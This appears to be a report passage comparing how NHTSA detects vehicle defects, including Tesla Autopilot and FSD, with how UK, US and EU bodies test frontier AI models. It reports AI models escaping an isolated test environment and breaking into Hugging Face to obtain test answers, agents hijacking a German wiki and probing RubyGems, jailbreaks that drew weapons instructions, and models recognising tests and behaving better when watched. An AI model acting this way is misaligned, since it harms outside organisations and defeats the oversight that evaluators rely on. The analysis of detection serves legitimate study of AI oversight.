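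Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a recent example. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had certified them under all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), officials will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to the car. FDA or FAA officials would have reviewed that question before the product went into service.

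### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation works mainly from three kinds of information. Drivers send in complaints, about 75,000 in 2019. Manufacturers file quarterly "early warning" data on warranty claims, property damage, injuries and deaths. Since June 2021, a Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated-driving or driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

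Staff screen this material for patterns and score each possible defect by severity and frequency. The office's director then decides whether to open an investigation. The first stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which the office collects basic data from the manufacturer and aims to finish within 120 days. If the problem still looks serious, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and which it aims to finish within a year. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one themselves. After a recall, the office can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

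In 2019 the office oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations of all kinds, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions, so the investigation count understates what the staff achieve. The recall total overstates it because it includes defects that manufacturers found and reported unprompted.

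### The ignition switch that screeners passed over

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The recalls grew to 8.7 million vehicles. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

Drivers had been reporting the fault to NHTSA since 2003. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that a single employee screened every complaint the agency received, about 330 a day in 2014. He spent roughly half of each day on other work, which left about 45 seconds per complaint. He forwarded around a tenth of them to eight advanced screeners, and there was no assurance that anyone would look at the rest again.

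The later records point to a weakness other than this workload, although the workload seems enough to explain the failure. NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected models between 2013, when screeners had to start noting their reasons, and the recall. The first screener forwarded 27. Eleven of those alleged that the front airbags had failed to deploy, and the advanced screeners, who were supposed to study them, closed all 11, citing "minimal hazard" or no actionable trend. The advanced screeners each received only about four complaints a day, though they also had research to do. Three screeners who handled airbag cases had no training in airbags, and NHTSA had originally hired one of them to review child seats.

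Staff had missed several earlier chances:

- In September 2003 a driver reported that a Saturn Ion's engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches.
- In 2007 two employees reviewed a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had concluded that the switch probably kept the airbags from deploying, and had found five similar complaints on NHTSA's own website. Neither employee noted the link.
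- In November 2007 a panel rejected a proposal to investigate airbag failures that cited 29 crashes and four deaths. According to staff, the panel misunderstood when the airbags should deploy. It asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the screener who had that job left in 2008 and nobody took it over.
- In 2012 and 2013 GM submitted 13 field reports that may have concerned the defect. NHTSA's software couldn't read the file format GM was using for most of its reports, and staff reviewed only one of the 13 before the recall.

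The 2008 departure is an unusually well-documented case of turnover causing a regulator to lose track of a warning. A larger staff might not have prevented this, since all it required was for a manager to reassign the task. The trooper had one crash to study and access to public complaints, yet in his report he got closer to the cause than the federal specialists did.

GM made the defect harder to find by coding the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the components on NHTSA's list. The auditors did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything it knew. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so to check their early-warning data. The office's director told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system". Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement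 action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations. It also pointed out that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators were covering 265 million vehicles, and that the office's investigations had led to 1,889 recalls in a decade.

### More staff, but no more investigations

The office's staff then grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, according to the DOT's inspector general. But the office opened an average of 21 preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, down from 23 a year from 2015 to 2017. If investigations had grown in proportion to staff, the office would have opened about 37 a year.

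The 34 extra people may still have persuaded manufacturers to recall vehicles earlier, or screened complaints more carefully. But investigations still ran late. Of 35 that the auditors sampled, 33 missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days, about five times the target. The average for those from 2021 was 296 days, but half of the investigations in the 2021 sample were still open, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

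Staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. They also mentioned delays while leaders looked for tactful ways to reject petitions. In one case, the office decided against investigating because it expected the manufacturer to act after a discussion. Four months later, the manufacturer couldn't recall the discussion and had done nothing. Some investigators kept their notes on personal drives, where colleagues couldn't see them and might lose them if the investigator left. An earlier audit (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) found that the office had written a training plan for investigators but not carried it out.

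NHTSA replied that missed internal deadlines and incomplete files do not show that its safety work is inadequate. It sometimes keeps an investigation open to supervise a recall that has already begun. This is a reasonable objection to using the averages to measure missed failures, but it is less convincing for the high-priority issues that had not yet reached an investigation. The auditors picked ten of these, and more than eight months later the office was still reviewing five.

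### Autopilot: eight years from release to recall

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, according to AgriNews' *Why Tesla Autopilot is being recalled* (2023). The software keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from other traffic, but the driver has to supervise it. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

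Tesla crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new investigation on 13 August 2021. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million vehicles. The stated defect was that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. By then, NHTSA had sent investigators to 35 Tesla crashes since 2016 in which it suspected an automated system was running, and at least 17 people had died, according to Associated Press figures cited by Government Fleet.

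| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the investigation that led to the recall | October 2015 to 13 August 2021 | 5 years 10 months |
| Investigation to recall | 13 August 2021 to 12 December 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| Release to recall | October 2015 to 12 December 2023 | 8 years 2 months |

How long NHTSA took to detect the defect depends on what counts as detection. The agency noticed crashes early, learning of a death within eight months of Autopilot's release, but it took much longer to treat driver inattention as a predictable result of Tesla's design and not just the driver's mistake. More complaint screeners would probably not have sped that up much, although specialists in how people use automation might have. Better data may also have helped. The crash-reporting order took effect less than two months before the 2021 investigation opened, though that could be a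 coincidence.

The investigation took 851 days to produce a recall, compared with 485 if both stages had met their targets. Staffing could have contributed to the delay, but so could the complexity of the case and the negotiations with Tesla.

The remedy was a software update, which Tesla said would include more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a remedy before a manufacturer sends it out, so it tested this one afterwards. In April 2024 the agency closed the investigation and opened a recall query, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records. At least 20 updated vehicles had crashed by early May. When testers obscured the camera, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's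 *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

By January 2026, about 98.8 percent of the recalled vehicles had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few mechanical recalls come close to that rate, but it measures only delivery. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works, although it aims to complete recall queries within 120 days.

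The same difficulty has come up with Waymo's robotaxis, which kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether that fix had worked.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and glare

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles most of the driving but still needs an attentive driver. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four mandatory crash reports described collisions in poor visibility, one of them fatal. It upgraded the case 517 days later, on 18 March 2026, to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had linked nine incidents to the possible defect and was looking at six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into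 Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

FSD is supposed to recognise when its cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla began working on an update in 2024, but NHTSA did not know which vehicles had received it, according to Briefly. Investigators therefore couldn't easily tell whether a crash involved the old software or the new. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that investigators also suspected Tesla of under-reporting similar crashes. Missing data seems to have limited the investigation more immediately than headcount did, though a larger team might have demanded the data sooner.

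NHTSA can legally require a manufacturer to hand over internal records. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests, with a deadline of 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer, according to ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One request concerned an internal document about radar, which Tesla had started removing from its cars in 2021 in favour of cameras alone. Tesla had handed over the document during the preliminary evaluation, so officials could then ask for the test records and messages behind it. But they had to open an investigation before they knew what to ask for. The maximum total fine, about $139 million, is small for a company of Tesla's size and comes to $43 for each vehicle under investigation.

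A separate evaluation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla did not immediately comment, but it updated its software that week. In October 2026 the agency began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's supporting evidence. Outsiders can spot this kind of AI failure far more easily than a missed tumour, because passers-by can film a speeding car.

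### The 2025 dismissals and the change in crash reports

NHTSA lost 4 percent of its staff in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed probationary workers across the government (Charniga and Lawrence 2025, *NHTSA culls 4% of staff as DOGE cuts hit auto safety agency*). The cuts were part of a drive by the Department of Government Efficiency, closely associated with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. An NHTSA spokesperson responded that the agency had grown by 30 percent under President Biden. It had 675 employees in fiscal 2023 and 805 in fiscal 2024, according to Dealership Guy's *Auto regulatory watchdog loses staff*, so losing about 32 people still left it larger than in 2023.

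The loss to NHTSA's automated-vehicle team may be more serious than the agency-wide loss. The team had only about seven members, and several were new enough to government to be at risk of dismissal. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*, citing the *Washington Post*, quotes a dismissed engineer as saying that few federal employees had been able to understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent". The engineer had just lost a job and may have overstated the damage, but losing two or three people from a team that small can remove a whole speciality. NHTSA does not appear to have published a later headcount for the team, so it is unclear whether the agency has rebuilt it.

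In June 2025 NHTSA also relaxed the crash-reporting order. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer had to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The change reduced paperwork, but it also meant that NHTSA no longer received reports of many minor crashes in which a pattern might first appear.

Even under the narrower rules, the count for Tesla's driver-assistance systems reached a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). The software may have become more dangerous, or people may have used it for more miles. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because the public versions of Tesla's reports leave out important details. Lambert found that after a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, Tesla reported that driver assistance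 had been engaged but redacted other information. NHTSA's engineers can still read the original reports, but the redactions make it harder for anyone else to notice what those engineers miss.

### Why the Tesla record can't isolate a staffing effect

The speed of the two Tesla investigations is weak evidence that the dismissals slowed NHTSA's work. The agency took ten months to upgrade its Autopilot investigation, in 2022, and 17 months to upgrade the one on FSD and visibility, which was under way when the dismissals happened. But preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 20 months, even though the defects office was growing at the time. NHTSA also kept opening investigations into Tesla after the cuts, which shows that it could still start them but not how well it could analyse the answers.

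The dismissals affected several people in the defects office as well as the automated-vehicle team. To measure the effect of the dismissals, researchers would need to know which investigations those employees had worked on, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published that. Researchers can't isolate the effect from crash counts either, because the reporting rules changed four months after the dismissals and Tesla kept updating its software throughout. A rise or fall in reported failures could reflect changes in the staff, the rules or the product.

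## Frontier-model test bodies: staff, turnover and what their tests have found or missed

NHTSA can count crashes, though the counts are hard to interpret, but the bodies that test frontier models for governments have nothing similar to count. Information about their results comes from system cards (the safety reports developers publish about their models), the bodies' own publications and the press. These sources show that government evaluators can find serious faults in AI models, sometimes within hours, but they contain much less information about what the evaluators miss.

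### Staff, money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest of the three main bodies. In June 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave it roughly 100 employees in May, which is probably too low, because the institute's own figure excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper also mentioned £360 million of government money, which is presumably a total for several years, since it is more than five times the institute's annual funding.

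CAISI, the US centre, is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff, which is the best public clue to CAISI's size. It suggests that CAISI had about 30 technical staff, or more if the comparison included the British institute's non-technical employees.

Reports put the British budget at between almost six and about eight times the US centre's, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress gave the US centre $10 million for the year, and the centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, the British budget is about $88 million. That is 8.8 times the $10 million from Congress, or 5.9 times the $15 million the centre has for the year if half the loan is included.

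The EU AI Office's safety unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan. Two months later the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The unit may have hired a few people, or the newspaper may have rounded up. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff across the whole office, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The figure of 36 doesn't show how many people in the safety unit can test a model themselves. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

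| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office safety unit (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | About 30, inferred from a comparison (July 2026) | 36 (July 2026); about 40 (September 2026) |
| Annual budget | £66 million (June 2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No routine tests before release |
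| Power to demand fixes | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Publication | Publishes research but keeps much of it private | Largely stopped in June 2026 | No known reports on individual models |

These teams have resources that headcount doesn't measure. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, uses software to send thousands of prompts automatically, so one tester with enough computing power can try far more attacks than several working by hand. The US centre can draw on evaluators from other agencies and test models in classified settings, according to NIST. Its own staff numbers may therefore understate the effort that goes into some evaluations.

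It is less clear how much the British testers can see. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold the details of training. Those details could help testers decide where to look, much as the documents Boeing kept in its internal files could have helped the FAA.

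The British institute's pay could also make turnover a problem. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Some described the job to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for a whole career. A steady supply of such people would keep the institute's skills current but make it harder to build the long experience that seemed to help patent examiners and factory auditors.

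### Leadership turnover at the US centre

The US centre has had more visible turnover than the other two bodies. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The resignation became public on 20 July, one day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

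The centre still had no permanent director in November. The head of NIST was also running the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

In April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. By 8 November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

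Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Supporters think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both sides can find support in the centre's earlier experience. Transformer reported that the centre had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, two of its most important AI decisions in 2026. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, but the outcome depended mainly on a contest among presidential advisers. These decisions also show that the US government can hold a model back even though its testing centre can't.

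None of this directly measures the loss of technical staff. A director can leave without any evaluators leaving, and Transformer found that testing and research were continuing as before. The centre's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The Associated Press mentioned departures from the centre but did not say how many people had left or whether they were testers. At the savings-bank office in Little Rock, by contrast, nearly everyone who left had worked on supervision.

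Leadership changes could still affect detection. New directors may change what the team tests, and developers may hesitate to share an unreleased model with an office whose leadership and reporting lines keep changing. Good evaluators may also leave if they can't publish their work or see it used. These effects are plausible, but no published evidence shows that any of them has caused the centre to miss a fault.

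### What the tests have found

By May 2026 the British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to the New York Times. Its staff had gotten models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. They took about six hours to break through the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

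The six-hour figure covers only the attack, not the institute's total time with the model. But if a skilled team can defeat a safeguard in less than a working day, lack of time is unlikely to be what stops evaluators from finding that kind of fault. They need the right skills and permission to attack the real safeguards, and a small team could have both.

The institute also measures what models can do without restrictions. In spring 2026 it tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute released its findings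 six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Developers respond to at least some of these findings. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. Those reports are weaker evidence of a fix than a retest, as Tesla's Autopilot update showed. A patch for an AI model may block the exact prompts in the institute's report while similar ones still work.

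The US centre has a shorter public record, with at least one clear success. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre appears to have found them after the product's release, so this was a success for post-market surveillance, though pre-release tests may have missed them.

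The centre has also published research on significant security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Anyone could download the models, so the centre didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them. American businesses could take the findings as a warning against using the models, but the models had already been released.

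| Body | Model or product | Reported finding | Timing | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | ChatGPT's newest model, spring 2026 | A way past safeguards against hacking advice | About six hours of attacks | Companies generally try to fix faults and report back |
| UK institute | Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Findings from safety tests | Published six days after the announcement | Anthropic had already kept the model from the public |
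| UK institute | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Several vulnerabilities; ability to sustain long cyber operations | Not stated | Not stated |
| US centre | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Apparently after release | Fixed within one business day |
| US centre | DeepSeek's models, 2025 | Significant security weaknesses | After release | None reported |
| US centre | Anthropic's Mythos or Fable, 2026 | Unpublished | Days before the model went offline | Not stated |

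The EU's safety unit is not in the table because no results from its own tests are public. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so the lack of public results is weak evidence about its ability.

Most entries in the table lack some of the information needed to study detection. A system card might record that the institute found a vulnerability but omit the number of testers, the hours they spent or the version they tested. Without those details, researchers can't calculate how many faults a tester finds in a day, even for a single model.

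### Why the cards credit Britain and not the United States

Transformer observed in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. The US centre's smaller staff may partly explain the difference, but a smaller staff would be expected to produce fewer findings, not necessarily zero. If the cards together listed six British findings, for example, a centre a third of the size that worked equally well would find two on average, and by chance would find none about 14 percent of the time. So even if staff numbers fully determined the results, two cards would be too few to show it reliably.

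The two bodies also appear to look for different things. The US centre often tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can't reveal flaws in a safeguard that the developer has switched off. The British institute has a red team whose job is to break safeguards. If "vulnerability" in the cards mostly means a way around a safeguard, the comparison favours the British institute.

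Secrecy is another strong explanation. In June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The centre still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute the following month, but the halt may well have covered American models. Trump's June executive order also assigned classified tests of models' hacking abilities to other agencies, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's letter. A serious finding could therefore exist without appearing in any system card.

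If the NSA withholds a finding from the developer, the developer can't fix the fault. Officials may have good reasons to keep a method of attack secret for a while, but users are left almost as exposed as if testers had missed the fault. The British institute also shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies, so a comparison of public findings is incomplete for both countries.

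Finally, the developers write the cards and decide which outside tests to describe and how much credit to give. Nothing requires them to list every finding. OpenAI publicly praised the US centre in 2025, which shows that a small American team could find a serious flaw and that a developer was willing to acknowledge it. The centre is therefore less likely to have lacked the skill in 2026, unless the people who found the flaw have since left.

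Differences in remit and secrecy seem to explain what the cards report at least as well as staff numbers do. The cards would be stronger evidence about staffing if both bodies had attacked the same safeguards on the same model version and published all their findings.

### Who detected the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out difficult cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype it had never planned to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left out some of the protections it uses on public products.

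Hugging Face caught the intrusion, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The attacking models had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The intrusion began |
| About 11 | Hugging Face detected it |
| 13 | The intrusion ended |
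| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, having told law enforcement |
| 19 | OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI realised that its models were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI said so publicly |

The detection date is inferred from a Tom's Hardware report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The later dates come largely from an OpenAI presentation that Willison summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have some stolen credentials cancelled, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

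OpenAI has said that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fits the timeline if it refers to activity in OpenAI's own systems. But the victim found the break-in first, within about two days, while OpenAI took 11 days from the start to connect it with its own models.

Government officials seem to have learned of the intrusion in two stages. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July but couldn't name a culprit, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The EU's AI Office learned of OpenAI's role from the company. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July and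 OpenAI didn't know of its role until the 20th, so in OpenAI's case this can only mean before the company's own announcement, and probably by a day at most.

This casts doubt on Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU found out from a company blog post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. But Benifei's underlying point still holds, because the office depended on OpenAI to tell it. The public timelines don't show when the British institute or the US centre learned of OpenAI's role.

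The British institute had measured the ability that made the intrusion possible, so it would be unfair to count the incident as a simple miss. In its own statement, OpenAI cites an evaluation by the institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex cyber operations over long periods. The failure lay in how OpenAI contained and monitored its models during a test, and nothing suggests that the institute had a chance to inspect those arrangements.

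OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so even a much larger team of pre-release testers would probably not have examined it. An inspector would have had to be there while the work was going on, as with the missing bolts at Boeing.

After the incident, OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Both have expertise that most governments lack, and OpenAI said they would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. But the developer again chose its own assessors, and did so after the harm had happened.

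### Incidents that took longer to surface

Other incidents were less serious but took longer to reach the regulator. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, according to independent security researchers who published their account in September. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident by 18 September but had not received a formal report.

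If the researchers are right, more than three months passed between the incident and its public discovery. The AI Office may have known earlier through informal contact with OpenAI, so its own detection lag may have been shorter. The public learned of the incident from outsiders who had no special access to the models, just as bystanders with cameras have recorded faults in robotaxis.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident to the AI Office, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as saying it had. Euractiv was referring to one of its earlier articles, so it may have missed a report that OpenAI filed in the meantime.

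EU law requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is unclear how serious an incident has to be and how far the law covers models that a developer is still testing. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, described the Hugging Face case as legally murky because the AI Act generally exempts tests before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difference could be whether a released model was involved, since an intrusion by an internal prototype alone would fit the exemption more clearly.

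This uncertainty limits what more staff could achieve. Even with enough people to read every report on the day it arrived, the AI Office might still not hear about an incident that the developer considered too minor to report or that the law didn't cover. NHTSA had a similar problem with General Motors, whose records of a fatal crash didn't name the faulty part.

### The EU's first requests for information

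The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, it also asked developers of the most capable models, which the law classes as posing "systemic risk", about their duty to assess and reduce that risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitored its use after release. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but said the Commission had left out some developers it had already been in close contact with.

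In October, Virkkunen said that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face intrusion and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. These were probably the August requests and not a second round, since the topics are the same.

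The questions about outside evaluators are a sensible use of a small team. Even if 40 people can't test every important model themselves, they can find out whether someone else has had enough time and access to do it. But written answers can leave things out, as Boeing's documents for the 737 MAX did, so someone in Brussels has to notice the gaps and ask for the underlying test records.

Companies have to answer formal requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. If a developer challenged a request on those grounds, the office would need lawyers as well as engineers to pursue the request.

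At the same time, the Commission was asking more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules. Different staff may have handled that work, so the inquiry doesn't prove that the safety unit was overloaded. The New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews about AI policy in several places, reported that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act. It also blamed fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive, and hiring more evaluators would not relieve those fears.

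### Why three bodies cannot reveal a staffing effect

A comparison of the three bodies can't isolate the effect of staff numbers, because the bodies also differ in other ways. The British institute has the most technical staff, but it also has the largest budget, a team dedicated to breaking safeguards and more freedom to publish. The EU's unit has the strongest legal powers and has had them for the shortest time. Even if staff numbers were unrelated to results, the two would rank the three bodies in the same order one time in six.

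It is hard to judge the effect of turnover from changes over time at the US centre, even though its leadership changed while the British institute's stayed fairly stable. The administration stopped most of the centre's publications in June, between the removal of one director and the resignation of the next, so any later drop in published findings could reflect secrecy, turnover or both. The models were also changing quickly, so testers in September weren't looking for the same faults as testers in March.

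The British results have a different limitation. If the institute has found major gaps in every leading model, more staff can't increase the share of models in which it finds at least one, though they might find additional gaps or find the first one sooner. A useful study would have to count separate gaps, grade them by severity and record how long each took to find.

It would also need a rough estimate of the total number of faults. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model and a smaller team finds 5. The published findings would be the same whether the model had 25 faults or 200. If it had 25, the larger team would miss 5 and the smaller one 20, so the extra staff would cut the number of missed faults by 75 percent. If it had 200, the teams would miss 180 and 195, and the extra staff would cut the number by only about 8 percent.

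When two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of faults. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the overlap between two rounds of captures. Suppose a larger team finds 20 faults and a smaller team finds 5. If 4 of the 5 are also among the 20, the larger team has apparently found four-fifths of all the faults, which suggests a total of 25. If only one of the 5 overlaps, the estimate rises to 100.

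With numbers this small, the estimate would be very rough, and probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. But it would give researchers a minimum for the number of missed failures, which they don't have now. The British and US bodies have tested models together since 2024, so they could try this if each kept its results from the other until both had finished. They would also have to agree on what counts as one fault, since dozens of prompts may exploit the same weakness.

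The public incidents don't provide a total either. The cases at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German website became known because someone outside OpenAI noticed unusual activity or because OpenAI disclosed it. None of the three test bodies is publicly known to have found them first. The bodies may have been looking in the wrong place, but they may also have prevented other incidents by finding faults that developers then fixed, which would leave little public trace.

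### When a model can recognise a test

Most product tests rely on the product behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested, which may not be true of AI models. A model can pick up clues in a prompt, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark question, and respond differently from how it would in ordinary use. The British institute is studying whether models do this. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had made remarks suggesting that it recognised a test in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. The model probably recognised tests more often than that, because it could do so without remarking on it.

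Dangerous behaviour can be much harder to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of realistic situations, evaluators who run 150 separate tests have about a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the model recognises 80 percent of the tests and behaves well in all of those, that chance rises to 55 percent, and the evaluators would need about 750 tests to bring it back to 5 percent.

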